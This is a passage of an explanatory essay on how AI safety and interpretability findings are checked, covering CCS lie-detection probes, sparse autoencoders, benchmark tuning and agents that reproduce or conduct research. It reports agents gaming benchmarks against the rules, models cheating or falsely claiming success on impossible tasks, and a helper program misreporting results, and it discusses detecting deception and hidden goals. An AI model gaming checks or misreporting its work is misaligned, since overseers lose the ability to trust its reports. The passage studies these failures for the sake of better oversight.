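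Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the test datasets. On the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. For one model, they also put wrongly answered questions before each real one. The accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

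A rerun would probably reproduce these percentages, since later researchers also got high accuracy with similar prompts. But inferring knowledge from accuracy depends on Burns and colleagues' assumption that truth has a consistency that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

### Why the loss can't single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss doesn't support this assumption. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter z. Suppose that a probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the question contains a z, and does the reverse when it doesn't:

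| What the probe does | p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question contains a z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The question contains no z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can't decide | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calls both versions true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Calls both versions false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss in the first two rows is as low as it can be, and its calculation doesn't use the letter z, so any other property would work equally well. A probe that only detected z would fail, because it would give both versions of a question the same output. The probe has to combine the z with the final "Yes" or "No", but a probe for truth has to do something similar, since whether "Yes" is right depends on the question.

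This proves that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues note that a linear probe may be unable to express some of them. Which probe training finds depends on what stands out most in the activations, and finding that out takes experiments.

In their first experiment, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones without the extra word, but adding it reduced their accuracy to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to separate prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and did so perfectly.

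The next experiment replaced "Banana", which nobody would put in a real dataset, with a more natural cue. The prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her opinion of each review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a third experiment, Alice didn't state an opinion about the text in question, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer about companies but did well on everything else. The other unsupervised methods still mostly gave the right answers here.

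A probe trained on the correct answers worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the information, but the unsupervised methods had found something else.

The Alice experiments matter most for safety. Catching a model in a lie requires knowing the model's own view, and CCS might instead find the view of a character in the text. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. Under either explanation the probe isn't detecting the review's sentiment, but a further control would be needed to show that it tracks an opinion.

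The original study had no dataset with a second prominent property unrelated to the truth, and nothing in its code would prompt anyone to build one. A team at Google DeepMind built one after spending a long time trying to get CCS to detect deception.

In the original results, two simpler methods that ignore the consistency rule had already scored 70.1% and 70.2%, about a point below CCS. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is easy to find in a model's activations. Another researcher, Scott Emmons, concluded from the same figures that the consistency rule contributed little to CCS's accuracy. An agent could have reproduced every figure in that table without considering either interpretation.

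### The authors' side, and what came later

Burns and colleagues checked whether the CCS probe was just picking up a quirk of one dataset by training it on one and testing it on others. It usually did about as well, and probes trained on Amazon reviews were right 71.8% of the time on average. Fabien Roger, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), agreed that CCS finds something the datasets share, but thought it was still unknown whether that is what the model believes. He also found quite different probes that were about as accurate on most datasets, and asked future researchers to compare their probes with random ones.

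Burns and colleagues also acknowledged in the original paper that they had not tested CCS on a model that was actively lying, and they suggested doing so as a stress test. They noticed that the model behaved much the same when the questions placed before the real one had correct answers, so the extra text may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual rather than misleading.

Burns has argued elsewhere that a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, though neither paper counted them. They reason that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each of those sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth.

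Later work has supported parts of both positions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to give wrong answers when a certain name appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without that name could often still find the right answer on prompts that contained it. This is encouraging, but training such a probe requires knowing beforehand in which contexts the model is truthful. By contrast, *Still no lie detector for language models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that CCS and another probing method failed to generalise "in very basic ways". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito and colleagues, 2024) tried to repair CCS by sorting the question pairs into groups and subtracting the averages within each group, so that a distracting property would stand out less.

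The most thorough recent test is in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger. They ran CCS and several other methods on Llama 3.1, using datasets closer to the conditions in which someone might need these methods. One dataset consisted of political claims, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the claims by leaning even when prompted for accuracy. On another dataset, they tended to detect toxic comments, whichever property the prompt specified.

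Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets made up almost entirely of one kind of example, as someone looking for rare malicious code would have. The methods were poor at detecting malicious commands even with a balanced training set, partly because they picked up on features such as length, and they often did worse with an unbalanced one. A third test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no right answer. Many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the maths, and one marked every liberal opinion as correct. Combining several probes, or adding some labelled examples from an easier task, helped only in some cases.

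A summary of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* warns that such failures can go unnoticed. Unsupervised elicitation methods are most useful when people don't know the right answers, but without those answers nobody can see that a method has gone wrong. Good results on ordinary benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method will work where it is needed.

Some developers of newer methods now look for these limits themselves. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a test that they expected their own method to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and didn't tell the model. The method did no better than guessing.

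### Stored facts and untrained networks

Other results in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, would also reproduce. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to find where a language model stores a fact. They took a prompt about a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, and added random noise to the model's internal representation of the landmark's name so that the model could no longer answer correctly. They then restored the original activations one place at a time, and restoring those in certain middle layers brought the answer back. When they changed the weights in one of those layers, the model stated a different fact.

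To test whether tracing shows where to edit a model, Peter Hase and colleagues edited other layers as well in a 2023 study. They found almost no relationship between how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit there worked. A rerun would confirm both the tracing and the successful edits, but the conclusion drawn from them, that tracing shows where to edit, was too broad. Tracing can still show which activations affect an answer, and related techniques remain standard tools.

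Another common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activations down into many features, each active on only a few inputs. A language model then writes a description of each feature, and the feature gets a high score if the description predicts when it is active. Researchers have taken high scores as a sign that they had found concepts the model learned.

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) added a missing control by training sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The scores were similar to those for trained networks. One reply is that text has structure of its own, some of which survives in a random network. Another is that the features in random networks mostly respond to particular words, while trained networks also have more abstract features. Heap and colleagues saw signs of this difference. The features in a trained network may well be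 real concepts, but the usual score isn't enough to establish that.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

A safety benchmark can be a poor proxy for safety even if every model's score on it reproduces exactly. Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) combined each model's results on tests of general ability into one capability score, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it across many models. The correlation was strong for several benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, a well-known test of truthfulness, but not for others, such as tests of whether a model flatters its user.

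If scores on a safety benchmark rise with general ability, a developer can report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". The benchmark may still be useful, because more capable models may really be more truthful. But to credit a safety method with the improvement, researchers have to compare models of similar ability. Chen and colleagues' study of deception largely avoids this problem by comparing each trained model with the same model before training.

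Measurement can be weak outside safety research too. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were presented as measuring something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that had no clear or agreed definition. Only about 16% came with statistical tests or uncertainty estimates.

### A rival method with less tuning

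The missing control can also be mundane, as in a dispute about how language models generate text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program called a sampler picks one. Min-p sampling first discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Minh Nhat Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p gave better and more varied text than established samplers, in a paper that ICLR selected for a talk in 2025.

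The main critic is Rylan Schaeffer, who also led the proposal for a refutations track. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) says that in one comparison min-p got about twice as much tuning as its main rival, top-p, and ten times as much as basic sampling. Extra tuning raises a method's best score even if the method is no better than its rivals. If ten settings are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average, which gives the method an unfair advantage over a rival tested at only one setting.

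A language model judged the texts in that comparison. The paper reported a win rate of 52.01% for min-p and 50.07% for top-p. According to Schaeffer, each sampler also had a score at another setting, 50.14% for min-p and 50.43% for top-p. Had the paper reported those instead, top-p would have been slightly ahead. A rerun at the published settings could reproduce the reported scores without revealing the others.

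To test the claim fairly, Schaeffer's group tried the same number of settings for every sampler on a set of school maths problems, using nine models and 31 temperatures. (A higher temperature makes the model more likely to pick an improbable token.) All the samplers then performed about equally well. The experiment took around 6,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $12,000, about a thousand times as much as an average attempt in RECLAIM.

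The idea for this test came from one of Schaeffer's labmates, who spent three months trying to improve on min-p before realising that almost any sampler would look best if it got more tuning than the others.

Schaeffer says the original authors met the critics twice and corrected some of the paper. They added human ratings of basic sampling that they had collected but left out, and withdrew their figures for how many projects used min-p. They also responded with a new human study, using a different task and different participants, and kept their main claims. Schaeffer says the new study doesn't show an advantage for min-p either, except at high temperatures, where every sampler's text gets worse. He thinks nobody would choose those temperatures in practice.

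The min-p authors probably see those temperatures differently, since their title begins "Turning Up the Heat". If they meant min-p mainly for high temperatures, the dispute is partly about how widely their claim applies. Schaeffer is also a party to the dispute, and conferences have rejected his critique several times. His equal-tuning result is still the strongest part of his case because it depends least on anyone's motives.

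Meanwhile, the claim had spread. A prize-winning NeurIPS 2025 paper found that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and it tested min-p as a way to increase variety. The answers stayed similar, so the paper concluded that developers would need to change how they train models. But if min-p doesn't increase variety, that experiment can't show whether a better sampler would help. A rerun of this second paper would presumably reproduce its results too.

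### When an agent agrees with the experts

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could reach the published conclusions about several circuits. A circuit is a group of components inside a model that work together on one task. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has a circuit for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It consists of 18 attention heads, which move information between words.

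Haklay and colleagues gave an agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, the list of components in each of six circuits that people had already analysed, and had it work out what each component did. It proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its ideas, using about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions, and GPT-5 matched the explanations to the published ones.

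The agent's explanations agreed with the experts' often enough to look competitive, though seldom perfectly. But a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and couldn't run its own experiments did about as well, so the agent's experiments apparently added little to its score.

Memory could account for some of the agreement. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the Mary-and-John circuit, it listed the heads by number and described what they did without running anything. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task and had mostly avoided the original paper's terms. In other tasks, it showed no sign of having memorised the paper but could guess something close to the published answer, because a small circuit has a limited number of plausible explanations.

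To test whether the agent was using its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results for the Mary-and-John circuit with scrambled versions of them. Scrambling would hardly affect an agent working from memory. Accuracy stayed about the same until the mixture was 70% scrambled, then dropped sharply, so the agent did depend considerably on the evidence. It is less clear why accuracy held steady below 70%. The agent may have been relying on memory, or it may still have been able to see the pattern through the noise.

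The agent wasn't always wrong when it disagreed with the experts. One paper had described a head in another model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The published label has some support, but a grader who treated it as the right answer would have penalised the agent for a reasonable doubt.

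They suggest a measure that doesn't need an expert's answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. In all five tasks they tested, the experts' groupings scored better than random ones, and the agent's average score fell in between. In four of the five, the agent's groupings also tended to score higher when they were closer to the experts'. The exception was the Pythia circuit with the doubtful label, where either the new measure or the experts' grouping could be wrong.

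Anyone who asks an agent to reproduce a well-known safety finding should first check, in a separate session without tools, how much of the finding the agent can already describe. Another fairly easy test is to scramble some of the evidence. If the agent reaches the published conclusion from meaningless data, its agreement is not evidence for the finding.

### Questions for the expert

Reproduction can expose conceptual errors, as it did with a flawed theorem in the ICML trial. But most of the problems above came to light because someone thought of an experiment that wasn't in the paper. An expert, or possibly an agent, could start with these questions:

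- **What else could produce this score?** Add a prominent feature that has nothing to do with the claim, as Farquhar and colleagues did with "Banana" and "Shed", and see whether the method follows it.
- **Would something that can't have the property score just as well?** Try a random probe or an untrained network.
- **Does the method still work without its main idea?** If a simpler version does nearly as well, the paper's explanation for its success may be wrong.
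- **Did every rival get the same amount of tuning?** Ask for the number of settings tried and all the scores, including the ones the authors didn't report.
- **Does the score rise whenever models become more capable?** If it does, compare models of similar ability.
- **Whose view does the measure capture?** It could be the model's, a character's, or that of the people who wrote the labels.
- **Has anyone tested the use that people make of the result?** Knowing where a fact affects an answer didn't tell researchers where to edit it.
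- **Could the agent have known the answer already?** This matters most for famous results with few plausible explanations.
- **How would anyone notice if the method failed in real use?** If nobody will have the right answers, find a similar task where someone does and try to make the method fail there.

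## How much of the expert's judgement agents can take over

When an expert asks whether an untrained network would score just as well, the hard part is thinking of the question. Answering it is a matter of programming, and an agent that has just reproduced a paper already has the code, the data and a working installation. The extra runs are often cheap too. In RECLAIM, an average attempt used about $9.50 of computing time, so four more random seeds would add less than $40. This raises the question of how many of an expert's questions an agent could answer, and how many it could think of itself.

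### Questions that become mechanical

| Question | What an agent can do once someone has asked it | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the improvement larger than chance? | Run more seeds of both methods | Whether an improvement of that size matters |
| Did the rival get the same tuning? | Try the same number of settings for each | Which rivals and settings are reasonable |
| Does the method need its main idea? | Remove the idea and rerun | What the main idea is |
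| Would a network that has learned nothing score as well? | Repeat the analysis with random weights | What a similar score means |
| Does the method follow something irrelevant? | Add a distracting feature to the data | Which distractions are likely in real use |
| Does the result hold for other models? | Repeat the experiment on several | Whether those models resemble the one that matters |

An agent can rerun an experiment with more random seeds while knowing very little about the paper. It needs to know much more to choose a distracting feature, because the choice depends on what the method might be picking up by mistake. A standing checklist can include the step of adding a distracting feature, but the agent would still have to come up with a specific one, such as the word "Banana" or Alice's opinion. Some tests are also expensive, as the equal-tuning test of min-p was.

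*The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a study of how to evaluate interpretability research, introduces MechEvalAgent, which runs a project's code as well as reading the write-up. On 30 pieces of research, the agent found failures that a review of the write-up alone had missed. It worked from a fixed set of questions that people had chosen beforehand.

### Whether agents think of the tests

Agents sometimes invent a good control. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a concept, such as cats or the Portuguese language, and asked which of a sparse autoencoder's 131,072 features best represented it. The agents wrote their own test texts and used a tool to measure how strongly each feature responded.

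In the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded to sentences about cats with a strength of 33. The agent then tested the feature on "Copycat killer", which got 44, and "Catalytic converter", which got 25. The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it and chose the same feature as the experts. The task was built around such comparisons, but the agent came up with those phrases itself.

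The same model did badly when looking for a Portuguese feature. It tested its candidate on the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, and submitted it even though it responded more strongly to English (4.5) than to Portuguese (3.8). Another model, GLM-5.2, was looking for a feature for medical symptoms. Its candidate responded with a strength of 70 to a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and the agent called this negligible in its report. Both agents designed a control that exposed the problem, then misread the result.

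Across 20 tasks, the best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for finding features that separate the right texts from the wrong ones, compared with 98.9 for the experts' features. The gap was much larger for steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activations to change what it writes. The best agent scored 31.5 on steering, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because their tool showed only how features responded to text, so they apparently couldn't try steering before submitting. Some of the experts' features also came from a public list of features for steering.

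### Two questions from unpublished papers

In a reproduction, the paper's authors have already chosen the question and designed the experiment. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent has to make those choices in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They used the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas a language model adopts, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike the data it usually receives.

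For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, including an extension, to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had $3,000 for model fees and access to GPUs and the web. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then reviewed the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

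The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They thought the data and experiments were poorly chosen, the conclusions went beyond the evidence and the writing was hard to follow. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

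The original authors said that the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the agents dropped them after small tests, often on artificial data, and replaced them with safer, less interesting ones. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and tried no new ones after that, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

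The reviews that the agents received during the work are more directly relevant to checking. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft as a conference referee would and never accepted one. It also found many of the faults that the human experts did. For example, Nguyen objected to the "huge leap" from a few failed signals to a general conclusion, and the AI reviewer had written that six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage". But the AI reviewer mixed its most serious criticisms with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again.

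An expert's judgement includes knowing which fault is serious enough to reject a paper, and the AI reviews conveyed little of that. It is also unclear how well they could tell sound work from unsound. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. One of the outside reviewing tools did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

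The personas agent nevertheless ran one test that any expert would have wanted. After an AI review rejected its draft, it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and its main claim no longer held. The min-p paper lacked this kind of fair comparison. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent hid or misrepresented an experiment to save a conclusion. A helper program made up or misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught every case. This behaviour is useful for checking papers, which doesn't require inventing a research programme because the paper already supplies the claim.

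Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. The agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and showed nearly all the same weaknesses.

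### When people have already defined success

Agents do much better when somebody has turned the goal into a score. Chen and colleagues gave their agents benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including caving in to a user's mistaken belief, helping with disguised harmful requests, inventing facts and revealing private information. Twenty-eight human researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the humans achieved 20%.

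The humans couldn't revise their ideas, so a comparison among the agents is more informative. Agents that started from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had also reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. On problems like these, finding a good idea is apparently easier than getting a good score.

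Before the agents started, Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark to make sure that it measured the right behaviour. They expect a similar division of labour in future, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for methods and people refining what the agents find.

The researchers also had to anticipate how a score might mislead. In one experiment, agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. Refusing more requests is the easiest way to look safe, so the researchers had added a check for refusing harmless ones. Of the 73 versions that the rules rejected, 69 failed this check, including the agents' highest-scoring version, which scored 48. The best version that the rules allowed scored only 21.6.

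That check also requires judgement. The rejected version averaged 1.9 for needless refusals on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with about 1.0 for the untrained model. A developer might or might not accept that much extra caution for such a large gain in safety, and an agent can only apply the limit it is given.

Another check disqualified a method if the trained model had clearly become worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Because the test sets were small, a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass as noise. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten of the reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them, yet all ten passed. Chen and colleagues state that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Someone who saw only the word "pass" wouldn't know there was a loss to consider.

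The later scan for cheating also found ten cases in which an agent built training data to imitate a benchmark's format and tried to get it past the reviewing model, although the rules banned benchmark data in any form. Another agent planned to borrow a trick from the sycophancy test and noted, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". These counts include attempts that the reviewer blocked, and none of these methods reached the top three for its problem. The scan covered the agents' reasoning as well as their code, which probably made such plans easier to spot. Anyone who commissions a reproduction and keeps only the code and results would lose that evidence.

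### Why errors might survive review

In that study, Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed them and confirmed the cases of cheating. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why such an arrangement might fail even if every agent is honest. They write about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. They worry that developers will use agents to gather the evidence that the next model is safe, find the evidence convincing and release a dangerous model.

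Bowkis and colleagues start with the problem that a developer can't safely test a possibly dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers instead use proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's activations, and someone has to judge how much these show. Bowkis and colleagues say that tasks like this have no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed.

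This part of the argument has the best support, and the history of CCS illustrates it. Researchers can test a proxy where they know the truth, such as on a model they have trained to give wrong answers. Such a test can expose a bad proxy, but it can't show that a good result will carry over to a model that learned to deceive on its own, so an expert still has to judge whether it will.

They also argue that the remaining errors will mostly be ones reviewers tend to miss. If training rewards an agent for work that reviewers approve, the agent learns to avoid the mistakes they notice but not the others. Review alone has a similar effect. Suppose some drafts contain 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. That leaves five obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. The total has halved, but 90% of the remaining errors are subtle, so a second review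 of the same kind would find few of them.

A different kind of review might find many more, as FabScore did when it checked the code behind papers that AI reviewers had judged mainly from the text. The agents' mistakes in the two NeurIPS questions were also plain to an expert. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as the work gets harder. They report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claims success in 29% of attempts. People can count those cases because they already know the tasks are impossible, but they don't know the answer in advance when the open question is whether a model is safe.

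Agents may also make some errors that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name. Once somebody has seen a mistake like this, it is easy to search for, so a list of known mistakes would help.

Their third point is that agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes. The available evidence is suggestive. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy took the same basic approach, though the agents also shared a literature survey and a leaderboard. Models from two companies failed in similar ways on the question about tables. But the agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* chose different features for Portuguese, some of which made the model write in Portuguese while others did nothing,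 so different models don't always make the same mistakes.

One objection is that human review has all these faults, since researchers also rely on proxies, write to please reviewers and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues agree, citing the nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues describe two occasions when NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

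Bowkis and colleagues answer that science usually recovers because later experiments expose the mistake, but a developer who wrongly decides that a dangerous model is safe may not get another chance. This is a strong reason for caution, but it applies equally to evidence gathered by people. They argue that agents are the greater danger because agents' errors could be harder to find, but they don't measure whether this is so. Agents are also easier to study than people in some ways, because an agent can leave a full log and researchers can run it a hundred times on papers with planted errors to see what it misses. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses agents to look for them.

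### What ten agreeing checks are worth

Shared mistakes matter most when someone combines evidence from several papers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering some evidence that a new model has no hidden goals. If all ten assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

A standard formula gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose that *n* checks each estimate the same quantity, that their errors have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two checks have a correlation of *r*. The average of the checks then has a variance of

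σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent checks would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent checks that the *n* checks are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten checks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*:

| Correlation of errors | 3 checks | 10 checks | 100 checks | Upper limit |
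|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has hidden goals, and each of the ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, their combined evidence favours safety by 1,024 to 1, and the chance of hidden goals falls to about 0.02%. If they are equivalent to only 1.8 independent papers, the evidence favours safety by about 3.5 to 1, and the chance is still nearly 7%. (This assumes normally distributed errors as well as equal correlations.) A developer who wrongly treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 300, even if every paper were correct.

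Suppose two agents each wrongly pass 10% of false claims, and a claim must pass both. If their errors are independent, only 1% of false claims get through. If their verdicts on false claims have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get through, so adding the second agent removes less than half of the wrong passes.

The formula's main weakness is that it gives every pair of checks the same correlation. Two runs of one model probably share far more errors than runs of models from different companies. Suppose the correlations are 0.8 and 0.2 respectively (invented figures). Ten runs of one model are then worth 1.2 independent checks, less than the 1.7 from a single run of each of two models from different companies. Five runs of each are worth 1.9.

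The correlation also depends on the kind of error. Running more seeds averages out the luck of a single run, but every run repeats any mistake in the released code. A rebuild by the same model avoids that mistake but may add one that the model often makes. Of the three, only a replication with a different measure can expose a bad proxy. Ten reruns, even by different models, are therefore a poor substitute for a rerun, a rebuild and a replication. For the ten papers, an eleventh would be most useful if it tested the theory they share.

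Checks that don't depend on a language model's judgement are especially useful. Ding and colleagues note that proof-checking software can confirm a mathematical proof regardless of what wrote it, and that a laboratory measurement can contradict an agent's claim. They found nine systems that run the whole cycle from hypothesis to result and back without a person. Seven of these just repeat their runs mechanically. Only one has outside validation within the cycle, and it predates agents built on language models.

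A person can also serve as a partly independent check. If an expert is as accurate as one agent and makes unrelated errors, adding the expert to ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 raises the effective number of independent judgements from 1.8 to 2.8. This requires giving the expert's view about a third of the total weight. If all eleven count equally, the effective number is about 2.2. The expert's errors may also be related to the agents' errors, since agents learn from human writing and human approval.

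Measuring the correlation between checkers' errors requires claims whose truth is already known, including some false ones. The verdicts alone are not enough, because two good checkers agree mostly by being right. A commissioner without such a set of claims can still have an expert recheck a random sample of the agents' passes, in addition to the failures and doubtful cases that would go to an expert anyway. If nearly one in five passes were wrong, as RECLAIM's figures might imply, a sample of 30 would almost certainly include at least one wrong pass. Rechecking the sample at an hour per pass would cost about $4,500. If the expert finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%, and higher still if the passes include errors that the expert wouldn't recognise.
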